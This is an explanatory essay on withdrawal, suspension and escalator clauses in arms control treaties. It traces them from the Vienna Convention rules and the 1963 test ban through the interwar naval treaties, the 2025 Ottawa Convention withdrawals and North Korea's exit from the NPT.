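# Withdrawal and suspension clauses keyed to rivals' conduct, in arms control treaties and AI proposals

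## What it means to leave or suspend a treaty

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. Most of these treaties contain an exit clause, which lets a party stop carrying out the treaty in certain circumstances, usually after warning the others. Such clauses are familiar from nuclear arms control, and proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to include them.

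A government is unlikely to promise to give up a weapon if it must keep that promise while a rival secretly builds the same weapon. Withdrawal and suspension clauses address this problem by giving it a right to stop complying. But that right is equally useful to a government that no longer wants the treaty and needs a respectable reason to leave. A departure is a pretextual exit when the stated ground for leaving is not the real one. Drafters have long looked for wording that protects a party whose rival cheats without giving an excuse to a party that simply wants to leave.

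### Withdrawal, suspension, expiry and countermeasures

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. Two neighbouring states, Arden and Brell, sign a treaty that limits each to 100 long-range missiles. The treaty lasts twenty years but allows either state to leave early on six months' notice. In the eighth year, Arden counts 130 missiles in Brell using satellites.

Arden could withdraw, which means leaving the treaty lawfully and permanently. Withdrawal takes effect only when the six-month notice period ends, so Arden must keep to 100 missiles until then. After that it may build as many as it likes, and it would have to negotiate again to restore the limit. Because the treaty has only two parties, the departure of one ends it. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out general rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under its Article 70, the end of a treaty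 frees the parties from future performance but does not affect rights they have already acquired under it. If Brell owed Arden money for dismantling work done in the fifth year, it would still owe the money.

Arden could instead suspend the treaty, which means it stops observing the limit for a time while the treaty stays in existence. Once the suspension ends, Arden must come back down to 100. During the suspension, Article 72 requires the parties to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's return to operation. A suspending state that built 300 missiles in hardened silos would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

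A treaty expires without anyone deciding to end it. If Arden waits until the twentieth year, the treaty ends on the date fixed in its text, and neither state has to give notice, state a ground or accuse the other of anything.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits in response to another state's earlier wrong, provided that the act is proportionate and reversible. Suppose that Arden keeps to its 100 missiles but responds to Brell's extra missiles by closing its ports to Brell's ships, although a separate shipping treaty guarantees them entry. The shipping treaty remains in force throughout, and Arden must reopen the ports when Brell gets rid of the extra missiles. Countermeasures fall under the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks any obligation, and Article 73 expressly excludes that body of law from the Convention.

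### The default rules

States can write almost any exit terms they like into a treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies the rules for what they leave out, and under Article 42 a party may withdraw from a treaty or suspend it only if the treaty or the Convention allows it.

Under Article 54, a party may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties that say nothing about leaving. If Arden and Brell's treaty were one of these, neither could leave under Article 56 unless it was established that they had meant to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implied a right to leave. Even then, the departing state would have to give at least twelve months' notice.

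Article 57 applies the same rule to suspension, which is lawful if the treaty provides for it or if all the parties agree. The missile treaty has a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, so Arden may leave for good on six months' notice but has no general right to pause. It also may not keep the limit on missiles and drop the inspections, because under Article 44 a state that uses a treaty's withdrawal clause must withdraw from the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise. To suspend the treaty unilaterally, Arden must find a ground in the Convention itself.

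The obvious ground is material breach, under Article 60. A party commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without legal justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Exceeding the limit by thirty missiles would surely qualify, but filing a data report a week late probably would not. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one allows the other to end the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. Brell's cheating therefore lets Arden choose between ending the treaty and suspending it, which the exit clause did not.

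With more parties the rules are tighter. If ten states had signed the missile treaty and Brell had broken it, the others would have these options:

- All nine, acting unanimously, could suspend or end the treaty, either in their dealings with Brell alone or among all ten.
- A state that the breach specially affected, such as a neighbour within range, could suspend the treaty between itself and Brell.
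- Any of the nine could suspend its own performance towards everyone, if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the rest.

A cap on missiles fits the last description well, since a limit of 100 is worth less to every party once one of them has 130. But a state acting alone can only suspend the treaty. Ending a ten-party treaty over a breach requires the agreement of all nine parties not in breach, and a state that wants to leave without that agreement must use the withdrawal clause. Any terms on breach that the parties have written into the treaty take precedence over Article 60.

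Under Article 45, a state loses the right to rely on a breach if it knows the facts and then agrees that the treaty continues, or behaves as though it does. If Arden has satellite photographs of a breach but acts for six years as though the treaty continues, it cannot then use that breach as its ground when it wants more missiles.

Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state may not rely on a change that it caused by breaching an international obligation owed to another party.

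A state that relies on any of these grounds must follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no party objects, the state may go ahead. If one does, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after twelve months, any of them may start conciliation. The state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

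As worded, Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only when a state relies on grounds in the Convention itself. A party that leaves under the treaty's own exit clause has to satisfy only that clause. The looser the clause, the less reason a government has to accuse a rival of breach, give evidence and sit through objections instead of using it.

The United States has never joined the Convention, but it treats much of it as custom, meaning rules that bind states through general practice even if they have signed nothing. An online encyclopedia's entry on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lists the United States and India among the non-parties that recognise the Convention's legal standing. American officials reasoned similarly before the Convention existed. In July 1963, in *Telegram From the Department of State*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told American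 negotiators in Moscow that, in his department's view, no state has a right to withdraw from a treaty unless another party violates it, international law recognises an exception, or the treaty itself provides for withdrawal.

### The supreme-interests clause

Rusk was writing about the withdrawal clause that became the model for most nuclear arms control treaties. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article IV of the treaty (*Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere*, 1963) gives it unlimited duration but lets a party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty ...". The party must give all the others three months' notice.

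None of the three governments had asked for exactly this withdrawal clause. In *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, Averell Harriman reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no such clause at all. Gromyko argued that any state could imagine events that might make it withdraw, but that dwelling on them in the text would spoil the treaty's effect on public opinion. Lord Hailsham, for Britain, agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce at a wedding, but he still thought it better to set down the circumstances in advance, partly because a treaty without a notice period would let any party withdraw suddenly. The Soviet Union and the United States each already had an outside country in mind. Gromyko said that his government would have to reconsider the situation if France went on testing. Harriman had the same worry about China, which had not yet tested a weapon, and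 he wanted language broad enough to cover a Chinese test without naming any country.

The American draft of 17 July was much narrower than the clause the parties eventually signed. Harriman and Fisher set out its terms in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. A party could reconsider its position only if it determined that another party had failed to observe the treaty, or that any other state had done what the treaty forbade. It then had to consult the others and give at least 60 days' notice. The notice was valid only if given between 60 and 120 days after the event, so that a state had time to think but could not invoke an old grievance later. Hailsham liked the draft because it limited the right to leave, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*.

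Gromyko objected to any wording that singled out possible violators. But Harriman had told him that the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, would not accept one without a withdrawal clause. On 18 July Gromyko offered his own version, based on "extraordinary circumstances", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*. The next day Harriman asked him to replace that phrase with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments, and to add a time limit so that nobody could use an explosion in the distant past to justify leaving. Gromyko refused even a neutral mention of a nuclear event, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. He said that broader language would cover explosions anyway and that everyone would understand what it referred to.

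Rusk replied that the Soviet wording would make the treaty "totally illusory", since a party could cancel it on ninety days' notice for any reason. He suggested that the delegation explain the difference between a power and a right. A state always has the power to abandon a treaty when its supreme national interest is in danger, whatever the text says, but it has a right to withdraw only on agreed terms. A state that leaves on those terms does less damage to the standing of treaties in general than one that abandons a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Gromyko agreed that states could leave whenever they chose, but concluded that the text therefore need not list the circumstances.

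The two sides compromised within three days. On 20 July Gromyko offered to describe the circumstances as "related to the contents of the treaty", and Hailsham welcomed this as a substantial improvement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. On 22 July Harriman settled the remaining differences through the English translation. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, the English text would say "subject matter" instead of "contents" and "extraordinary events" instead of "extraordinary circumstances", while the Russian text would stay the same.

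The phrase "if it decides" in Article IV makes the clause self-judging, meaning that the state that wants to leave also decides whether the conditions for leaving exist. The other parties have no vote, and the treaty doesn't refer the question to a court. Treaty law requires good faith, so a government that announced a danger it knew to be imaginary would violate that requirement, but Article IV gives no one the authority to rule that it had done so.

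"Extraordinary events" seems to require something unusual that happened at a particular time, which would exclude a standing condition of the world or a new opinion within a government. This is a reasonable reading of the English, but it rests on a change from "circumstances" to "events" that the negotiators never made in the Russian. The two texts are equally authentic, and the general rule in Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* is that terms have the same meaning in each. A state could therefore argue that extraordinary circumstances are enough.

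The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". The United States had wanted the clause to name a nuclear explosion, and this phrase is all that remains of that proposal. It rules out a quarrel over trade or a disputed border. How much else it rules out depends on how one describes the subject matter. A rival's new bomber may well qualify if the subject is the nuclear balance, but not if it is nuclear explosions in three environments. The departing state also chooses the description, since it decides whether the whole condition is met.

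The phrase "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country," as written, requires that the interests be of the gravest kind and that events have already put them at risk. But governments claim to know such interests better than any outsider, so the main constraint is what a government is willing to assert in public.

Article IV of the 1963 treaty requires a departing state to give three months' notice but not to explain its decision, although Gromyko had spoken several times of states leaving and giving their reasons. The final text dropped the American draft's duty to consult and its window of 60 to 120 days. Three months was still roughly what Washington wanted. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), John McCone, the director of the CIA, told colleagues on 21 July that 60 to 90 days would be enough and that he preferred a shorter period to a longer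 one.

Later drafters kept the formula but tightened the procedure for leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found "extraordinary events" language in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, among others. North Korea later relied on it to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A party leaving the Biological Weapons Convention must send a statement to the United Nations Security Council. *Article IX*, an American analysis of the exit terms of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reports that a party must give six months' notice to the other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, its depositary and the Security Council. The party must also state the events that it regards as jeopardizing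 its supreme interests. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice, and a state at war when the notice runs out cannot leave until the fighting ends. These additions delay a departing state and make it give its reasons in writing, but the state still decides for itself whether events justify leaving, as it did under the 1963 treaty.

### Three kinds of trigger

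The phrase "extraordinary events" covers three different reasons a government might want to leave or suspend a treaty: another party has broken it, a state outside it has done something dangerous, or the government has changed its mind about what its own security requires.

Breach by a party is the best understood ground for leaving or suspending a treaty. Arden can try to prove that Brell has 130 missiles, and Brell can dispute it. Suspension suits this case because Brell can correct the breach. Arden stops observing the limit until Brell dismantles thirty missiles, and then both return to it. The default rules already cover this, so Arden would have a remedy even if its treaty had no clause on breach.

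A response to a non-party's conduct has no such backing. Suppose that Brell keeps to the treaty, but a third neighbour, which never signed, builds 200 missiles. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so the neighbour has broken nothing and Article 60 does not apply. Article 62 might, but only if the parties had not foreseen the danger, and negotiators usually have. The negotiators in Moscow had discussed French and Chinese tests by name. The notes to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* record that on 23 July Washington told Harriman that if the Soviet side made a formal statement about France, the United States would have to make one about China, which had already indicated that it would stay out. Neither government could later have called such a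 test unforeseen. Parties that want protection against an outsider therefore have to write it into the treaty. They also have to decide how much outside arming is enough to trigger that protection. Arden and Brell might agree on the amount, since both are now threatened.

A state's changed view of its own security is the hardest case to handle. Suppose Brell complies and no neighbour arms, but a new government in Arden concludes that 100 missiles were never enough. Nothing has happened that an inspector could count. The conclusion may be honest, and even correct. Brell might, for example, have built missile defences, which the treaty does not limit, and so made Arden's 100 missiles less effective. The conclusion may also be a cover for ambition, and other governments cannot tell which. The default rules barely cover this case, because a change of opinion is neither a breach nor, by itself,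 a change of circumstances.

The American draft of the test ban treaty of 17 July 1963 allowed a party to withdraw only if another party broke the treaty or a state outside it conducted a nuclear test. The clause that the three governments signed covers both cases and also allows a government to withdraw because its view of its security has changed, as long as it can link that change to some event connected with the treaty. A party that withdraws does not have to tell the others which of the three grounds it is relying on.

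## When an outsider arms: the interwar naval treaties and the landmine ban

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty had France and China in mind but named neither. Between the world wars, the leading naval powers signed treaties that explicitly stated what a party could do if a state outside the treaty built more or larger warships. The 1997 landmine ban has no such provision, and in 2025 five European states gave notice that they were withdrawing from it, citing the threat from Russia, which is not a party.

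### The Washington treaty and Japan's notice

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to halt a race in battleship building. The treaty capped the total tonnage of replacement capital ships, essentially battleships and battlecruisers, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16-inch calibre. The treaty's text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States.

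Under Article XXI, a party could call a conference if it believed that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. Amending the treaty required every party's agreement, so an outsider's building programme did not release any party from its obligations. Article XXII allowed a party at war to suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. The others then had to consult, and if they could not agree on temporary changes, each could suspend too. Even then, no party could turn scrapped ships back into warships or take over ships that its yards were building for foreign navies.

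Article XXIII allowed any party to end the treaty on 31 December 1936 by giving at least two years' notice. If nobody did, the treaty would continue until two years after some party gave notice. A party did not have to state a reason, and its notice would end the treaty for all five. All five had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for notice that would end the treaty in 1936. The UK Parliament treaty record lists the notice as effective on 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after the treaty was signed, and the treaty lasted just under fifteen years, so Finke's statement that Japan acted at the end of a 24-year period does not match the treaty's dates.

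In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system, which allowed it three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan did not accuse anyone of cheating or cite an outsider's conduct. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had all refused. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty.

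Article XXIII required no grounds for giving notice, so Japan needed no pretext and could say openly that it wanted different terms. It also remained bound for two more years. But while Japan objected to the ratios, its notice also ended the limits on ship size and gun calibre, which Britain, France and the United States still wanted.

### Article 21 of the 1930 London treaty

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted tonnage totals for these ships in Part III, but France and Italy did not join that part. Britain could hardly promise a fixed number of cruisers while France and Italy could build as many as they liked. The three governments therefore included Article 21, an early escalator clause. Such a clause lets parties exceed a limit by a stated or proportionate amount when another state exceeds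 it, while the rest of the treaty stays in force.

Suppose that France had begun a large cruiser programme. The procedure would have run as follows:

1. Britain decides whether the new French ships have materially affected the requirements of its national security. The decision is Britain's alone.
2. Britain notifies the United States and Japan of the extra tonnage it needs, the categories of ship concerned and its reasons. It may then build, with no vote and no waiting period.
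3. The United States and Japan each become entitled to a proportionate increase in the same categories.
4. All three governments consult through diplomatic channels.

The limits on every other category would have stayed in force. The proportionate increase preserved the balance among the three parties and gave each a reason to claim no more tonnage than it needed, since any claim would also let the other two build more. But a French programme that worried only Britain could also have led to larger American and Japanese fleets.

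In 1936 the parties used Article 21 much more loosely than its wording suggests. Britain had decided to invoke it over the conversion of four Hawkins-class cruisers. Japan wanted to keep more submarines than the treaty allowed it at the end of that year, and the American government suggested that it invoke Article 21 too. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the Japanese embassy's explanation that national defence required the submarines "in the present international situation". The embassy did not mention new construction by any outsider, which was the article's condition for its use. The American government nevertheless accepted Japan as "the sole judge" of whether its security made the extra tonnage necessary, provided that Japan used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising the limits.

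Washington had therefore waived the condition and insisted only on the procedure. Little was at stake, because the limits on submarines were about to expire, and the other parties at least learned what Japan was keeping. But the episode suggests that when parties to a treaty with an escalator clause find it convenient to accept an increase, they have little reason to check whether an outsider caused it.

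### From 14-inch guns to 16-inch guns

Japan walked out of the talks on a successor treaty in January 1936. The United States, France and Britain, with several of the Dominions and India, still signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936) on 25 March. They gave up on limiting total tonnage and instead limited the size and guns of individual ships. Each party had to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship at least four months before laying its keel.

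The treaty was to last until 31 December 1942, with no general right to withdraw before then. Its drafters wrote a separate escape clause for each kind of problem they expected. A party at war could suspend obligations, but it had to specify which ones. Another clause let parties build larger cruisers if any power's cruiser construction materially affected their security.

Under Article 4, capital ships could carry guns of at most 14 inches. But if any party to the Washington treaty failed to agree to this limit before the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the maximum would automatically rise to 16 inches.

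The other powers tried to persuade Japan to accept the 14-inch limit. A State Department telegram of January 1937 reported that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had all accepted it, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that the British ambassador would ask Japan whether it meant to be the only one opposed. Japan replied that it opposed limiting the quality of ships without limiting their quantity, according to Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. The British Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that Japan had formally declined on 27 March (Hansard, 1937). The limit therefore returned to the Washington treaty's 16 inches. An MP suggested that the treaty was now worth practically nothing, and Eden disagreed.

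This release worked smoothly because everyone already knew what the new limit would be and could see whether Japan had agreed by the deadline, without anyone having to prove what Japan was building.

### From 35,000 tons to 45,000 tons

The limit on the size of battleships was harder to adjust. Under Article 25, if a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the treaty's limits, each party could depart from those limits as far as it considered necessary for its security. It had to notify the others of exactly what it proposed and why, and all the parties then had to consult to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, every party could depart from the limits, subject to anything they had agreed in the meantime.

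By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. On 5 February Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances, and warned that they would otherwise have to assume the reports were true. Japan refused on 12 February, as Eden reported in Hansard (1938). According to the Waikato Times, in *Naval Building* (1938), Japan replied that it was unfair to imply it had violated treaties it had never signed, and illogical to treat its silence as evidence that it was building oversized ships. Japan offered to discuss limits on the quantity of ships first. *Navy Strength* reported that Japanese naval circles also justified the refusal by saying that a country with a weaker navy cannot do without secrecy.

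Silence was weak evidence, and the three powers had little else. The French government said, in a statement forwarded by the American chargé in London, that it had been unable to establish for itself that Japan was building such ships (Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). On 8 March Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any non-party had exceeded the limits, and that using Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection".

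American officials considered Article 26 instead. It covered any other change of circumstances that, in a party's own opinion, materially affected its security, so invoking it required no proof about Japanese shipbuilding. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the 1936 conference, preferred it for that reason, while the Navy wanted Article 25. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* notes that Article 26 released a party only from its announced building programme for the current year, whereas Article 25 lifted the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty's life. The drafters had sensibly attached the stricter condition to the larger release, but this meant that a government that wanted bigger battleships had to claim knowledge it did not have.

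Hull still thought Article 26 legally safer, but he agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties did. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed to cover the gap in the evidence by stating that Japan's refusal to give information left the parties no choice but to accept the reports about its ships. In effect, Japan would have to disprove the suspicion. It had no legal duty to do so, but it could have cleared itself easily if the reports were false.

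Japan had a chance to avoid this outcome. Its ambassador in London asked which assurances would make it unnecessary to invoke the clause. According to Johnson, the Foreign Office tentatively answered that Japan would have to declare that it had not built, was not building and did not intend to build ships beyond the treaty's limits. It would also have to supply maximum tonnages and gun calibres, and give due warning before departing from these assurances. British officials thought it best to invoke the clause promptly and keep talking during the three months before any release took effect. By 2 April Britain and the United States had given notice. The Times, quoted in *Strength of Navies*, saw a "bare possibility" that the three months might make the step unnecessary, but Japan did not give the assurances.

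On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons. The maximum gun calibre remained 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told the Commons that Britain had wanted a lower limit, but 45,000 tons was the lowest the parties could agree on. He said Britain would for the present build nothing above 40,000 tons (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day. Italy acceded to the three-power protocol in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

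### Whether the escalator clauses preserved anything

The best evidence that they did is the change in the American position. In March Hull had insisted that the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of accepting any upper limit on battleships while the treaty lasted, but after three months of compulsory consultation it accepted one. The parties also kept exchanging details of their ships, and France had said in April, according to *Navy Strength*, that it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that figure. Under the Washington treaty's exit clause, by contrast, one party's notice had ended every limit at once.

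The clauses did not restrain Japan, however. The reports were true. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Japanese naval circles said in April 1938 that American escalation might force Japan to build bigger ships, but by then *Yamato* had been under construction for nearly five months. The new limit of 45,000 tons was far below her displacement. Britain and the United States did not know her size when they agreed to it, and might not have accepted it if they had.

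The escalator clause was also vulnerable to secret cheating, because states could not invoke it against a ship whose true size they did not know. The German battleship *Bismarck* was officially 35,000 tons but actually exceeded 40,000. War broke out in Europe in September 1939, little more than a year after the protocol, so the revised limits never had a long test. For a short time they kept some order among states that still wanted limits, which is probably more than a general right of withdrawal would have achieved.

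### The Ottawa Convention and the five withdrawals

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Its parties agree never under any circumstances to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer them, and to destroy the stocks they have. An escalator clause can raise a tonnage limit from 35,000 to 45,000, but it would fit badly here because a treaty that allowed some mines would no longer be a ban. A party that feels threatened by an outsider's mines or armies can therefore only stay or leave.

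Article 20 gives the Convention unlimited duration but lets each party withdraw in exercise of its national sovereignty. A withdrawing state must notify the other parties, the United Nations Secretary-General as depositary and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. It need not cite extraordinary events or a threat to its supreme interests. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice, but if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

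In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing from the Convention, which no state had ever left. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it intended to withdraw. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

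Russia never joined the Convention, so it had broken no promise under it. The five states joined between 2003 and 2012, accepting that they would give up a weapon their most dangerous neighbour kept. Critics of the withdrawals can fairly say that this imbalance was part of the bargain. The governments answer that the risk of having to fight Russia had changed. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and has since laid mines there on a very large scale. Minefields slow an attacking army and channel it towards the defenders' guns, which matters most to small states with long borders and little territory to fall back on.

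Opponents also dispute the military value of the mines. The Convention does not ban anti-vehicle mines, which defenders can use along with artillery, drones and obstacles. Anti-personnel mines mostly kill and injure civilians, often years after the fighting has ended and on the defender's own land. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, decided to stay in the Convention, so the threat did not compel every government in that position to leave. But Norway's Arctic border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, and the governments of Estonia and Lithuania may reasonably weigh the danger differently.

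Even so, almost everyone believes the five governments gave their real reason for leaving, and they followed the withdrawal procedure in peacetime. The more serious worry is that a ban on a weapon matters most when a state is afraid enough to want the weapon, and under those conditions five parties decided within a few months that they could not keep to it. Other states that feel threatened can now point to their example.

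### Ukraine's claim to suspend

Ukraine ratified the Convention in 2005 and was still a party when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. But because Ukraine was at war, Article 20 delayed its withdrawal until the war ended, too late to serve its purpose. In July Ukraine instead told the depositary that it was suspending the operation of the Convention.

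The Convention contains no suspension clause. Ukraine argued that the invasion had created circumstances that did not exist when it joined and that it could not have foreseen, which is close to the wording of the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances. Several other parties objected, as did the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had pressed for the treaty. They pointed out that the parties had promised not to use mines under any circumstances, and that Article 20 expressly provides for a party at war. The drafters almost certainly foresaw war, since they wrote a rule for it. If a party could suspend the ban during a conflict, the rule delaying its withdrawal until the conflict ends would have almost no effect.

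The objectors have the stronger case on the text. Ukraine's best argument is about fairness. The wartime bar prevents a government from dropping the ban when it is most tempted to use mines. It restrains both sides equally when both belligerents are parties to the treaty, but only the state under attack when the invader is a non-party. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1936, by contrast, both allowed a party at war to suspend its obligations, because they aimed to prevent a peacetime arms race, not to regulate how anyone fought.

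The bar also affects states that are still at peace. If Estonia had waited for a Russian attack before giving notice, the ban would have bound it for the whole war. A government that expects to need mines in a future conflict therefore has a reason to leave while the danger is still uncertain.

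## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: North Korea's exit and Iran's threats

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on one day's notice, and governments still disagree about whether it lawfully did so. No other state has tried to leave, but Iran has often threatened to, most insistently since Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and again in 2026.

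The NPT took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties on the usual count. Parties without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five states that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. All parties may trade in peaceful nuclear technology. A state can therefore acquire reactors, uranium and trained engineers while complying with the treaty, then withdraw with much of what it needs for a bomb.

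### The terms of Article X

Article X, like the 1963 test ban, lets a party withdraw if it judges that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, with three months' notice to all the other parties. Unlike the test ban, it also requires the party to notify the United Nations Security Council and to state in the notice the events it regards as having jeopardized those interests.

The withdrawal does not need the Security Council's approval, as DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) points out. The Council can still impose sanctions and other binding measures on any state under the UN Charter once it finds a threat to international peace. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, and these are the five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons for the time being.

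A non-nuclear party's main inspection agreement with the IAEA normally lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. On the day a withdrawal takes effect, the agency loses its right of access to any site that no other agreement covers.

### North Korea's notice of 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until 1992. Samples from the first inspections of its nuclear centre at Yongbyon suggested that it had separated plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, more often than it had admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites where it suspected North Korea of storing waste from this work.

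On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw. It cited Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise that it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the IAEA's demand, which it considered a partisan attempt to open up its military sites. Britain, Russia and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. They had good reason, since the exercise took place in most years and the agency's demand was based on an inspection agreement that North Korea had signed. But Article X leaves the decision to the departing state, so the three governments could only state their disagreement.

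The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, without threatening a penalty. American and North Korean diplomats then met in New York and issued a joint statement on 11 June. In it, the United States gave assurances against the threat and use of force, including nuclear weapons, and North Korea said it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. In 1994 the two governments reached a wider bargain, the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

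The treaty's three-month notice period left time for talks in 1993, but it also gave North Korea a deadline to bargain with. By mid-June, North Korea had secured high-level talks with the United States without opening the two waste sites.

### One more day

The bargain broke down in late 2002. American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped delivering the fuel oil. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from Yongbyon and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending its suspension of the 1993 withdrawal and that the withdrawal would take effect the next day.

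North Korea reasoned that it had only one day of notice left to give, because its first notice had already run for the rest of the three months. It justified its withdrawal mainly by citing American hostility. President George W. Bush had called the country part of an "axis of evil", and it claimed he had made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. It also accused the IAEA of acting as an American tool. It said it did not intend to make nuclear weapons and that its nuclear work would, at that stage, serve only peaceful purposes such as generating electricity.

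North Korea's fear may well have been real, since two months later the United States invaded Iraq, another member of Bush's "axis of evil". But North Korea had been obstructing inspectors for a decade before Bush's speech, so the speech explains only part of its conduct. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### Whether North Korea lawfully left

North Korea's claim that it needed only one more day's notice to leave the NPT is weak. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule that lets a state pause the notice period and resume it years later. If states could do that, any party could give notice once, pause it on the last day, and then leave on a day's notice at any time, depriving the other parties of the three months' notice that Article X promises them. North Korea's best reply is that it openly described the withdrawal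 as suspended in its 1993 statement, which the United States joined. But the other parties to the NPT had not agreed to the suspension.

North Korea may have left the treaty despite the defective notice period. If its January 2003 announcement counts as a fresh notice, the withdrawal would have taken effect that April. Anyone who believes that North Korea never left has to argue that the announcement was not a valid notice. One such argument is that a state already in breach cannot use Article X to escape its obligations, but Article X contains no such condition.

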